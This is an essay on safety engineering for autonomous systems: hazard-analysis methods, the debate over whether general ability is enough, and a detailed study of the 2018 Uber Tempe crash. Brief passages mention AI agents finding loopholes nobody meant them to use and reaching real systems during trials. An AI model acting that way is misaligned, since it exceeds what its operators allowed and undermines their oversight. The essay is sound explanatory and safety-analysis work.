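# The specialised skills that safety engineering for autonomous systems requires

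## What safety engineering is and what general ability might cover

Safety engineering is the discipline of finding out how a system could hurt people, reducing that risk, and showing with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It developed around machines whose failures can kill, such as nuclear reactors, airliners and chemical plants. Most of its formal methods date from the decades after the Second World War, when the nuclear and airline industries had to win over a sceptical public. Commercial aviation is the usual example of its success. In 2022 the fatality risk for commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so someone who flew once a day could expect a fatal accident about once in 25,000 years. The figure appears in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report on what changes when engineers build machine learning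 (software that gets its behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules) into safety-critical machines.

Robotaxis are already among those machines, and AI agents, which act on computer systems rather than on roads, raise some of the same worries. The people who build these systems are often extremely good engineers, and they increasingly have AI models to help, so it's fair to ask whether safety engineering adds anything that such strong general ability wouldn't already provide.

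### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is the injury or damage itself, such as a pedestrian's broken leg or a burnt-out warehouse. A hazard comes earlier. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, defines it as a state of the system for which there are conditions under which a loss can occur, and gives the example of a runaway reaction in a chemical plant. For a robotaxi, one hazard is approaching a crossing too fast to stop for somebody who steps out. The hazard exists even if nobody steps out and no harm follows. The distinction is useful because designers control the car's speed but not the pedestrian. The handbook for Leveson's method, in the wording that the Eclipse Foundation reproduces, ties a hazard to worst-case conditions in the surroundings, so an analyst can't dismiss one by assuming the street will be quiet.

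Risk combines how severe a harm is with how likely it is, so it can describe both a reactor meltdown, which is rare and catastrophic, and a car crash, which is common and usually moderate. Since no system has zero risk, the National Academies call a system safe when its risk falls below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts for that use. The same aircraft can be safe enough for a military mission but not for paying passengers. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to decide that level together, so part of the job takes more than technical skill.

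### How engineers look for hazards

In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts with the individual components, asks how each can fail, and records the effects of each failure. A brake-pressure sensor might read too high, read too low, freeze at one value or stop sending a signal, and the analyst gives each of these failures its own row in a table.

A fault tree starts from the other end, with one unwanted event such as "the car does not brake", and traces it back through combinations of causes. Any one cause is enough under an OR gate, while an AND gate requires all of them to happen together, which can make the calculated probability very low. If each of two brake circuits fails once in a thousand trips, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same trip once in a million. But failures are not always independent. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond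 Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a Lockheed L-1011 that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the O-rings off three newly fitted oil plugs. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the AND gate calculation leaves it out unless the analyst adds the shared cause to the tree.

A Hazard and Operability study (HAZOP) is a method from the process industry. A team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "none" to each part of a design. For example, when the team applies "none" to the flow in a pipe, they ask what could cause the flow to stop and what effect that would have downstream.

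Leveson criticises the traditional tools because most are 50 to 70 years old and are based on the assumption that accidents begin with a failed component or a deviation from normal conditions. Software doesn't wear out, but it can cause an accident by doing exactly what its developers specified if the specification is unsafe. In her alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts look for unsafe commands, including those from equipment that is working correctly.

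Whatever the method, the thing one would most like to know about an analysis is its coverage:

coverage = real hazards that the analysis found ÷ real hazards that the system has

Nobody can count the denominator of that fraction in advance. Leveson describes a HAZOP of a fertiliser plant by a fully qualified team, whose leaders had decades of experience and whose results were independently reviewed. The HAZOP produced 436 actions but missed the need to shut off a seal-gas supply valve when one of the plant's units tripped, and that gap later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The number of actions is good evidence that the team was diligent, but hardly any evidence of how complete its analysis was. Leveson uses this example to promote STPA over HAZOP, so her comparison of the two methods deserves some caution, but the HAZOP's omission doesn't depend on that comparison.

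### Safe is not the same as reliable

Dulac and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety concerns whether anyone gets hurt. People often confuse the two, but a system can have either without the other.

A reliable system can still be unsafe, as it was when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993 on a wet runway in a crosswind. Its thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft on the ground, would not open, although no part had failed. As a sensible precaution, the software kept the reversers shut in the air. To detect a landing, it checked for a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The crosswind brought one side down first and the wheels slid on the water, so the software did not detect the landing immediately.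 The pilots could not override it. The reversers opened nine seconds after touchdown, and the aircraft ran off the runway, crashed and caught fire. John Thomas, who teaches hazard analysis at MIT, uses the case because the software operated as its designers had intended.

A system can also be unreliable but safe. A robotaxi that fails to start two mornings out of five is unreliable, but the failure hurts nobody. Dulac and colleagues give the example of a plant operator who ignores the written procedure because following it would cause an accident. That operator is unreliable in the engineer's sense, but safe. At Three Mile Island, the US nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, the accident happened because the operators followed the instructions from their training.

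### Autonomy, domain and competence

An autonomous system senses its surroundings, chooses what to do and does it without a person approving each step. One example is a robotaxi, and another is an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, browsing websites or sending messages.

An autonomous system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its designers built it for. The National Academies' example is a car that drives itself only in daytime on dry freeways. Car engineers put such a car at Level 4 on their 0-to-5 scale of automation because it needs no human help as long as it stays within its domain. This limit creates extra engineering work, because the car has to detect for itself when conditions fall outside the domain. If heavy rain starts, for example, it can't rely on a human driver to notice and slow down or go home.

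Competence, finally, means a demonstrated ability to carry out a role's tasks to a recognised standard. Thomas (2024) contrasts a short STPA tutorial, which ends at a set time, with a full course of about 40 hours of hands-on practice, which ends when participants have applied the method to a real system and met 25 certification criteria. People who attend the tutorial learn what STPA is, but completing the course provides evidence that someone can do it.

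### The general-ability argument

Now for the view that none of this needs specialists. The general-ability argument holds that engineers or AI models with enough general technical ability will cover a system's safety concerns without specialised safety skills. It has five steps:

1. Harm follows from how people build and use a system.
2. Able people or models can work out how the system will behave.
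3. They will look for the dangerous behaviour.
4. They will judge correctly how bad it is and how likely.
5. So they will cover the system's safety concerns.

General engineering ability may cover much of what safety engineering requires. Safety engineers themselves accept that good engineers routinely predict how systems behave, and whoever designed a braking controller probably knows better than any outside reviewer what it does on ice. Good engineers also know that things fail. When the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Security Mindset* (2008) that good engineering is about how to make things work, and the security mindset about how to make them fail, several of his readers objected. One pointed out that a lazy engineer picks the strongest bolt available, while a good one may want the bolt to snap before the expensive casting it holds together. Others cited Henry Petroski's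 *To Engineer Is Human*, a book about foreseeing failure that one of them had to read as a first-year student.

The best-known champion of this outlook in AI is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made the case. In a March 2024 interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun asked whether the jet engine makers General Electric and Snecma had a separate group specialised in turbojet safety. He answered no, "because a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet". He argued that AI likewise needs no special safety provisions, because better systems will be more controllable. About six months earlier, in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he had been sharper about the critics, saying that it takes little skill to imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but real talent and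 expertise to design one that doesn't. If he's right, the work of making a system safe is part of designing it well.

For AI models, the argument has come from managers. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) imagines a company that makes humanoid robots for elder care. Its leaders have seen language models speed up coding and documentation, and they wonder why safety engineering should be different. Some vendors and consultants already claim that AI-powered analysis cuts certification effort by 60 to 80 percent. A defender of the argument could add that a model can consult every published standard and many accident reports, and that boredom won't make it less careful late in a long FMEA.

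The engineers in LeCun's turbojet comparison are experts in turbojets, not generalists, and he argues that their expertise already includes safety. That is a narrower claim than the one about general ability. He might well resist the broader claim, because in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) he holds that there can never be a completely general intelligence and that any system has to be specialised.

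The choice of a jet engine also makes the argument look stronger than it is. The main danger with an engine is that it stops or bursts, so its reliability and safety are nearly the same thing, and LeCun moves from "safer" to "more reliable" within a single sentence. The trouble at Warsaw lay in a rule about when to use the engines, which themselves worked properly. An autonomous system consists largely of rules, written or learned, about when to do things.

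LeCun says that airliners took decades of fine-tuning, and TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died in this trial and error. Over that time, aviation also codified its safety practice in standards such as DO-178C for airborne software. So whether or not an engine maker has a separate safety department, its record is evidence of what excellent engineers achieved under a demanding safety regime, not of what they would have achieved without one.

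Errors in prediction, search and judgement also compound. Suppose a strong team can predict 90% of the dangerous ways its system might behave, looks for 80% of those, and correctly rates 90% of what it finds. Since 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 is about 0.65, the team misses or misjudges about a third of the hazards despite doing well at each step. These figures are hypothetical, but the multiplication applies to any values because each is a share of what the previous step left. The argument holds only if the team does very well at prediction, search and judgement together, and raw ability most obviously helps with prediction.

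Even prediction is less reliable than it looks when no one person understands the whole system. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during descent. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so the onboard software shut the engines down early and the craft hit the surface. The legs and the software both worked, so it's hard to attribute the loss to a lack of talent.

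### Whether able engineers go looking

In his essay, Schneier disputes the assumption that able people will look for danger in the first place. His opening example is a toy ant farm sold without ants, with a card on which the buyer writes an address for the company to mail them to. A friend was surprised that ants come by post, but Schneier noticed that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone. Later he describes a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and then wondered who else could have taken it. Both observations require a habit of asking such questions but no technical knowledge, and Schneier thinks this habit is far harder to teach than domain expertise such as cryptography.

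This is thin evidence, because it consists of a few anecdotes from a member of the profession they flatter, and the anecdotes are about attackers. One reader usefully distinguished ordinary engineering, which deals with failures that nobody intends, such as a flood or a lightning strike, from security, which deals with an opponent who picks the weakest spot. Most hazards in a car are of the first kind, so good engineering may be closer to safety than to security. The distinction is somewhat less clear for AI agents, since an agent that tries every route to finish its task can find a loophole that nobody meant it to use.

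A programmer who handled both building software and security at his own company commented that he could do either job, but never both on the same day. If that's typical, teams need someone with the time and the assignment to look for security problems more than they need extra talent. A team of brilliant builders with a launch date may have nobody with either.

Schneier's *The Importance of Security Engineering* (2012) describes his dispute with the writer Sam Harris over profiling at airports, which bears on how well people judge the severity and likelihood of a danger. Schneier presents the dispute as one between a security engineer and an intelligent layman who trusted his intuition. His verdict isn't worth much, because he was a party to the dispute. The research he cites is better evidence, particularly Paul Slovic's on risk perception and Daniel Kahneman's on cognitive biases, because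 it gives a reason to distrust untrained estimates of danger.

### What else there is to know

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who originated the UL 4600 safety standard for autonomous systems, gives a more concrete list. In the abstract of his Digital Futures talk, *Re-imagining Safety Engineering for Embodied AI Systems* (2025), he says that anyone working on AI in the physical world has to understand safety engineering, cybersecurity engineering, machine learning, and human-computer interaction. He goes through these areas in the Center for Auto Safety's podcast episode *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*.

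Koopman defines safety engineering as identifying hazards and reducing their risks, and he doesn't count driving around to see what happens. Software with no bugs can still do something dangerous. Cybersecurity matters because an attacker who gets into the system can make it unsafe. Machine learning matters because it breaks assumptions behind the older methods, such as that software does the same thing every time it runs, or that a person is available to decide that the weather is too bad. The human side covers how fast people react, how much they can take in, and the mistakes they will make even if a company blames them. In one of his examples, a Waymo robotaxi stopped at a red light, could not determine the colour with confidence, and queried a remote assistant, who answered that it was green. The car drove into the junction, and a rider on a light motorcycle fell off while trying to avoid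 it.

Koopman believes that many robotaxi problems came from teams with a gap in one of the four areas. He gives no count, and such a claim is easy to make in hindsight. He asks only for a basic understanding of each area, which a clever engineer could presumably acquire. His argument therefore counts much less against able people who do the reading than against able people with no training.

Siddique's account makes the reading look insufficient. He splits safety competence into five dimensions:

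| Dimension | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | The physics of the system, how its parts interact, how failures spread |
| Standards expertise | The applicable safety standards and approval procedures |
| Operational experience | How systems fail in use, learned from debugging and investigating incidents |
| Contextual understanding | How the same fault differs in severity from one setting and group of users to another |
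| Judgment | Estimates of severity and likelihood, corrected over time by real outcomes |

People are usually stronger in some of these than in others. A compliance specialist may know the car standard ISO 26262 by heart and still miss a new kind of failure, and an academic may understand the theory perfectly without having seen much equipment break. The severity of a failure also depends heavily on context. An unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is correctly rated as minor in a supervised factory cell, serious in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not react to a warning. Siddique adds that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for one system, so a newcomer's work can't be marked against a single correct answer.

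The first two dimensions can largely be learned by reading, which AI models do very well. Siddique argues that the last three form through years of making predictions and seeing what happens, and that giving a model more documents won't supply them. This is a serious challenge to the fourth step of the general-ability argument, which concerns judgement. But Siddique offers a framework with constructed examples and doesn't measure any engineers, and he leaves open whether AI systems could approximate these dimensions in some other way. His paper also models how people and AI models might divide the work. Thomas's 40-hour course suggests that an able person can learn a method in a week, so the disagreement is roughly about how much of the job consists of applying such methods.

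### Restricting the domain or generalising

The National Academies report approaches the problem through the cultures of safety engineering and machine learning. George Pappas, who chaired its committee, told Sara Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, that safety engineers restrict the domain until they can reach a certain level of safety, while machine-learning researchers try to build a model that generalises across all environments. His colleague Thomas Dietterich added that the machine-learning field has mostly cared about average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case.

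This affects whether able people can work out how a system will behave. A safety argument covers the conditions that its authors considered. The report says that the only description of those conditions is often "whatever was in the training data", in which case nobody can state where the argument stops applying. A machine-learning engineer may be superb at extending the range of conditions a model can handle, but each extension adds conditions that the safety argument must cover.

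Pappas also contrasts the 95 or 97 percent accuracy that might please a machine-learning researcher with the one-in-a-billion error rate that safety-critical engineers would like. The comparison is a bit loose, since mislabelling one picture is not the same as a whole subsystem failing, and designers can put backups and guardrails around an imperfect model. Still, the habits differ, and the report's first finding is that the two communities must reconcile their methods, standards and cultures. The committee doesn't conclude that machine-learning engineers can't do safety work, and one member, Jonathan How, suggests that companies train the engineers they already have.

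The cases ahead test different steps of the argument. The Tempe crash of 2018, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian although no component had failed, and the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers relied on a wrong assumption about pilots, both concern whether able engineers can predict how a system with people in it will behave. The Cruise robotaxi crash of 2023 concerns the search for hazards, including those created by a manoeuvre meant to keep people safe. Applying the car standards to a pedestrian braking system shows what trained judgement of severity and likelihood involves, and Waymo's record around school buses tests whether good driving statistics can replace that judgement. Experiments with AI models as hazard analysts test whether the argument holds for the models themselves, and the incidents in which AI agents reached real systems during trials test whether it holds for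 some of the most capable developers. The rules that demand proof of competence show where regulators have declined to assume its conclusion.

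## The Tempe crash of 2018: no component failed

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car belonged to the Advanced Technologies Group, the part of the ride-hailing company Uber that was developing an automated driving system. It was on a test route the group's cars had already driven about 50,000 times. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it for five of the last six seconds before the crash.

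The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators found no defect in the car's brakes, lights, suspension, steering or tyres that could have affected its performance, and the driving system reported no sensor or system fault during the trip. The software did mislabel a pedestrian, and the operator did neglect her job, so "no component failed" is true only in the narrow sense that nothing broke and the software ran as its designers intended. But a system under development can be expected to mislabel things sometimes, and the errors were fatal because of the way the rest of the design handled them.

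### The last 5.6 seconds

The car sensed its surroundings with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history (its previously recorded positions) and the usual goal of objects of that type. For example, the software assumed that the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane.

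| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
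| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The slight drop in speed had nothing to do with Herzberg. The car was preparing for a right turn at the next junction.

Each time the label changed, the software discarded her tracking history. Without that history, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. She was walking towards the car's lane the whole time, but no label lasted long enough for the software to detect this.

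Even if the software had correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It gave pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk, and she was about 380 feet from the nearest one. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

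At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the situation had become what Uber defined as an emergency, in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or while the operator took control. The operator got no alert when this second began. Uber told investigators that the delay was meant to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms.

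After that second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, even if braking harder would have made the collision less severe. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator first touched the brake 0.7 seconds later.

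### What the brakes could have done

The car had plenty of room when it first detected her. At 44 mph it was covering 19.7 metres a second, and its stopping distance at the system's own limit of 7 m/s² was

v² ÷ 2a = 19.7² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres.

Herzberg was 350 feet (about 107 metres) away when the system first detected her. So it could have started braking more than three and a half seconds later and still stopped before reaching her, without exceeding the limit on braking force.

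By 1.2 seconds before impact, the logged speeds put the car about 22.3 metres from the point of collision, which was too close to stop at 7 m/s². Full braking at that limit would still have reduced the impact speed to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres a second, or roughly 17 mph.

A car at 17 mph has about a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 39 mph. But the 17 mph figure does not include the time that braking takes to build up. Uber limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so the system needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which was more time than it had before impact.

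| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with build-up at Uber's limit of 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with build-up at 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted after the crash | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once, the average that police measured for this car on this road | Stops about 1.5 metres short |

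The last two rows are idealised, since no brake reaches full force instantly. But the second row shows that if Uber had removed the one-second suppression and kept the build-up limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph. This complicates the usual account of the crash, which mainly blames the suppression. An analysis has to examine the two settings together, along with the slow prediction that let the car get so close.

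### STPA, step by step

STPA is a method for finding this kind of combination. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. The example below applies them to the Tempe car only to illustrate the method. Neither Uber nor the NTSB carried out this analysis, and it draws on facts that came out after the crash.

The first step names the losses that the analysis should prevent, then the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is the death or injury of anyone on the road. Two hazards are enough for the example:

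- H-1: The car does not keep a safe distance from a person on the road.
- H-2: The car slows so abruptly that traffic behind it cannot avoid a collision.

Leveson and Thomas warn against entries such as "operator is distracted" at this stage. Distraction is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who starts from causes tends to overlook the less obvious ones. The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint, mostly by stating its opposite, such as "the car must keep a safe distance from people". Leveson and Thomas also call for constraints on what the system must do to limit the loss if the hazard occurs anyway. For H-1 that would be something like "if the car gets too close to a person, it must reduce the severity of any impact". Uber's rule against braking merely to soften a collision contradicts this constraint, so an analyst who knew the rule could have found the conflict before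 drawing any diagrams.

In the second step, the analyst models the system as a control structure, a hierarchy in which controllers send commands down and receive feedback from below. Each controller has a process model, its internal picture of what it controls. For a person, this is usually called a mental model.

| Controller | Commands it gives | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's test managers | Staffing, training, rules on phones, discipline | Cabin video, reports from staff |
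| Operator | Steering, braking, switching the driving system on or off | View of the road, a tablet, audible alerts |
| Automated driving system | Steering, throttle, braking | Radar, lidar, cameras, the car's own motion |

Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the control structure can expose flaws, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to make a safe decision. The operator in Tempe was such a controller. The design depended on her to take over during the second when the system suppressed braking, but she had no signal that it had detected an emergency and was holding back. Uber's managers had cabin video but seldom looked at it.

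In the third step, analysts check each command for unsafe control actions. Thomas (2013) had listed the four types in training slides five years before the crash: a command needed for safety that is not given, an unsafe command, a command that comes too early or too late, and one that stops too soon or goes on too long.

| Type | Braking command from the driving system | Takeover by the operator |
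|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not brake while a person is walking into the lane (H-1) | Does not take over when the system ignores a person ahead (H-1) |
| Given when unsafe | Brakes hard for an object that isn't there, with traffic close behind (H-2) | Brakes hard for a harmless object, with traffic close behind (H-2) |
| Too early or too late | Brakes only when the car can no longer stop in time (H-1) | Takes over only when the car can no longer stop in time (H-1) |
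| Too short or too long | Releases the brakes when the person's label changes (H-1) | Hands control back before the person is clear (H-1) |

Uber was worried about the table's entry on braking for an object that isn't there, and the worry was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those followed unnecessary braking. Uber's suppression rule reduced the risk under H-2 but increased the risk under H-1, and a table like this shows the two together.

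The fourth step is to identify how each unsafe control action could occur. The handbook distinguishes two kinds of loss scenario. In one, a controller gives an unsafe command, or fails to give a needed one, because of bad feedback, a wrong process model, a flawed rule or a broken part. In the other, the controller gives a safe command but the system doesn't carry it out properly.

For the missing braking command, scenarios of the first kind include these:

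- The system's process model shows a person standing still because her label has just changed and her history is gone.
- The model shows no crossing because the software doesn't expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk.
- The model is correct, but the emergency rule suppresses braking for a second.

In a scenario of the second kind, the driving system might start to brake and the startled operator might grab the wheel. Any steering input disengages the system, so its braking command ends, although the operator hasn't yet pressed the pedal. Something close to this happened in Tempe, where the operator steered before the impact and braked after it. With only 0.02 seconds left, the disengagement can hardly have made any difference there, but it might have in other circumstances.

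The operator's scenarios come from her mental model of the car. She has ridden the route many times and the car has nearly always coped, so she expects it to brake. According to the NTSB, Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the system had misclassified something. The system, however, suppressed its own braking partly to give the operator time to act, so the operator and the system could each end up waiting for the other.

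The fourth step depends most on the analyst, because the list of possible scenarios has no natural end. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for it, partly because new practitioners get stuck there and partly so that reviewers can check for gaps. Thomas co-wrote the handbook, and his admission that new practitioners get stuck means that knowing the four steps doesn't guarantee a good analysis.

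### What an FMEA alone would miss

An FMEA of the same car would list faults such as a lidar that stops sending data, a radar that reports a false distance and a brake actuator that sticks. Uber's design seems to have handled such faults with some care. If a sensor had an error, or even if the data recording had a problem, the driving system could disengage suddenly and alert the operator immediately. But when a collision was imminent and every component was working, the system gave no alert for one second.

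A good FMEA would probably also include the row "classifier gives the wrong label". The analyst would list the effect as a poor path prediction for a moment, and the safeguards as the next sensor reading, the emergency routine and the operator. The risk would look tolerable, and nothing in the row would prompt the analyst to ask what happens when the label keeps changing, or whether the emergency routine and the operator would work as safeguards in that situation.

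The suppression of braking might have no row in an FMEA table, because it was a feature rather than a failure. The same goes for the missing alert, the rule against softening a collision, and the absence of a goal for people away from crosswalks. An experienced analyst could stretch the method to cover some of these by treating design decisions as failure modes of a function, but FMEA doesn't prompt the analyst to do so.

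FMEA is still useful, because brakes do fail. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo, a competing robotaxi developer, uses FMEA, fault trees and STPA depending on the system. It states that STPA may be better at finding dangerous interactions, including those in which the intended function is itself deficient. Because the paper is the company's account of its own practice, it shows which methods Waymo thought worth using, but not how well they worked.

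### Automation complacency

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. The street lighting was good enough, and nothing blocked the view.

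The agency attributes her inattention to automation complacency, the decline in performance that results when a person doesn't monitor an automated system adequately. The research it cites found the effect in simulated industrial control, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail, so improving the automation can make the human backup less dependable. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

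This undermines the calculation that makes a human backup look so effective in a fault tree. Suppose, for illustration, that the driving system misses a dangerous situation once in 1,000 encounters and that its designers assume the operator looks away 1% of the time. If the two failures are independent, they happen together once in 100,000 encounters, but this rises to about once in 3,000 if the operator looks away 34% of the time, which is the NTSB's figure. The operator's attention also depends on how well the car has been driving, so the designers can't treat the two failures as independent.

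Streaming a television show at the wheel is arguably misconduct rather than a lapse of attention. Uber banned phone use while driving, and the operator had placed her phone in the console before the drive began. The NTSB calls her 26.5-second look a clear example of deliberate engagement in distraction, so its diagnosis of complacency may be a little generous. For a safety engineer, it matters more that Uber could have predicted either misconduct or inattention. Its video checks, which it admitted were infrequent, had identified 18 operators who broke the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. A rule that people are known to break is weak protection, and Uber already had cameras pointing at its operators.

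### The safeguards that Uber took away

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and recorded anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet for recording, gave both tasks to one operator, and was able to run more cars. The NTSB accepts that the tablet made recording easier, but points out that the remaining operator had more to do than before and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. Two people in the same car can both get bored, so they were not independent monitors, but the second person could still spot hazards that the first missed, and their presence reminded the first of the job and made it harder to watch television on duty.

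The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber and Volvo had arranged for them to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. They gave two technical reasons: Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and would probably misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them. In STPA terms, the second reason is a conflict between two controllers of one process, which is a standard thing to look for in a control structure. Uber and Volvo resolved the conflict by disabling the controller that was better at emergency braking.

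It is uncertain how much difference this made. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its braking would have avoided the collision in 17 by slowing the car enough for her to get across. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its model assumed ideal sensors. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians. In a more independent track test, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, reproduced the speed and the crossing with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

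Uber could defend each of these decisions individually. A developmental system needs some protection against false alarms, the two radars did interfere, and the tablet did simplify the second operator's work. But somebody needed to look at all the decisions together, because the protection against false alarms and the decision to turn off Volvo's braking both relied on the operator at a time when Uber had just given her more to do and was hardly checking on her.

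### Safety culture, and whose job it was

At the time of the crash, Uber's group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no safety manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations had that duty in addition to other work, and had no experience in safety management.

The NTSB groups these deficiencies under the term "safety culture", which it defines as the individual and group values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that reflect how an organisation approaches managing safety. Robert Sumwalt, the agency's chairman, called the actions of the car and its operator "symptoms of a deeper problem" when he opened the board's meeting on the crash, as IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reports.

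The term can be circular when used loosely, because after a fatal crash it is easy to decide that the culture must have been bad. The NTSB avoids this by citing facts that don't depend on the crash. For example, Uber's policy required drug tests before employment, at random and after accidents, yet the operator had never taken one, not even after Herzberg's death. The NTSB found no sign that impairment played any part in the crash, but the missed tests are good evidence that the company wrote safety rules and then didn't check whether anyone followed them.

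The agency's remedy is a safety management system with four parts:

- safety policy, which assigns roles and methods;
- safety risk management, which decides when the organisation needs new or different controls;
- safety assurance, which keeps checking that the controls work;
- safety promotion, which covers training and communication.

Uber lacked much of this. Its managers seem to have treated the change to one operator as an operational decision about fleet size. A working risk management system would have required someone to assess how the change affected safety.

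By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and had worked with Volvo to decide which system took priority. Its software now kept an object's tracking history when the object's label changed, and it allowed for jaywalking. Uber had also removed the suppression, put two people back in each car, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software recognised Herzberg at about 88 metres and braked in time. Uber could be expected to pass a simulation of an accident it already knew about, but its engineers were clearly able to solve these problems once they had identified them. For the safety management system, Uber hired people with long experience in the field, and it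 expected full implementation to take four to five years.

### Could anyone have found this beforehand?

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was predictable and avoidable, but he wrote this 20 months after it happened, when everyone knew what to look for. STPA has a related method for investigating accidents, CAST, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that it uses the same kind of control structure. A framework that suits hindsight so well can make any accident look obvious, including the one in the worked example above.

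STPA was already available. A year before the crash, *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) had applied it to a fully automated vehicle project at Continental, a large car parts supplier. A fairer test is to check, for each of the NTSB's findings, what Uber already knew and whether a structured analysis done without knowledge of the crash would have identified the issue.

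| Finding | What Uber had before the crash | Would a structured analysis have raised it? |
|---|---|---|
| No braking to soften a collision | Its own written design | Almost certainly, from the constraints in step 1 |
| One second of suppression with no alert | Its own written design | Almost certainly, in steps 2 and 3 |
| No goal for people away from crosswalks | Operators who met jaywalkers routinely | Very likely, in step 4 |
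| Inattentive operator | 18 violations of the phone rule and decades of research | Very likely, in step 4 |
| Volvo's braking switched off | Its own decision | Very likely, in step 2 |
| Lost tracking history | Its own software | Probably, if the analyst knew the software in detail |
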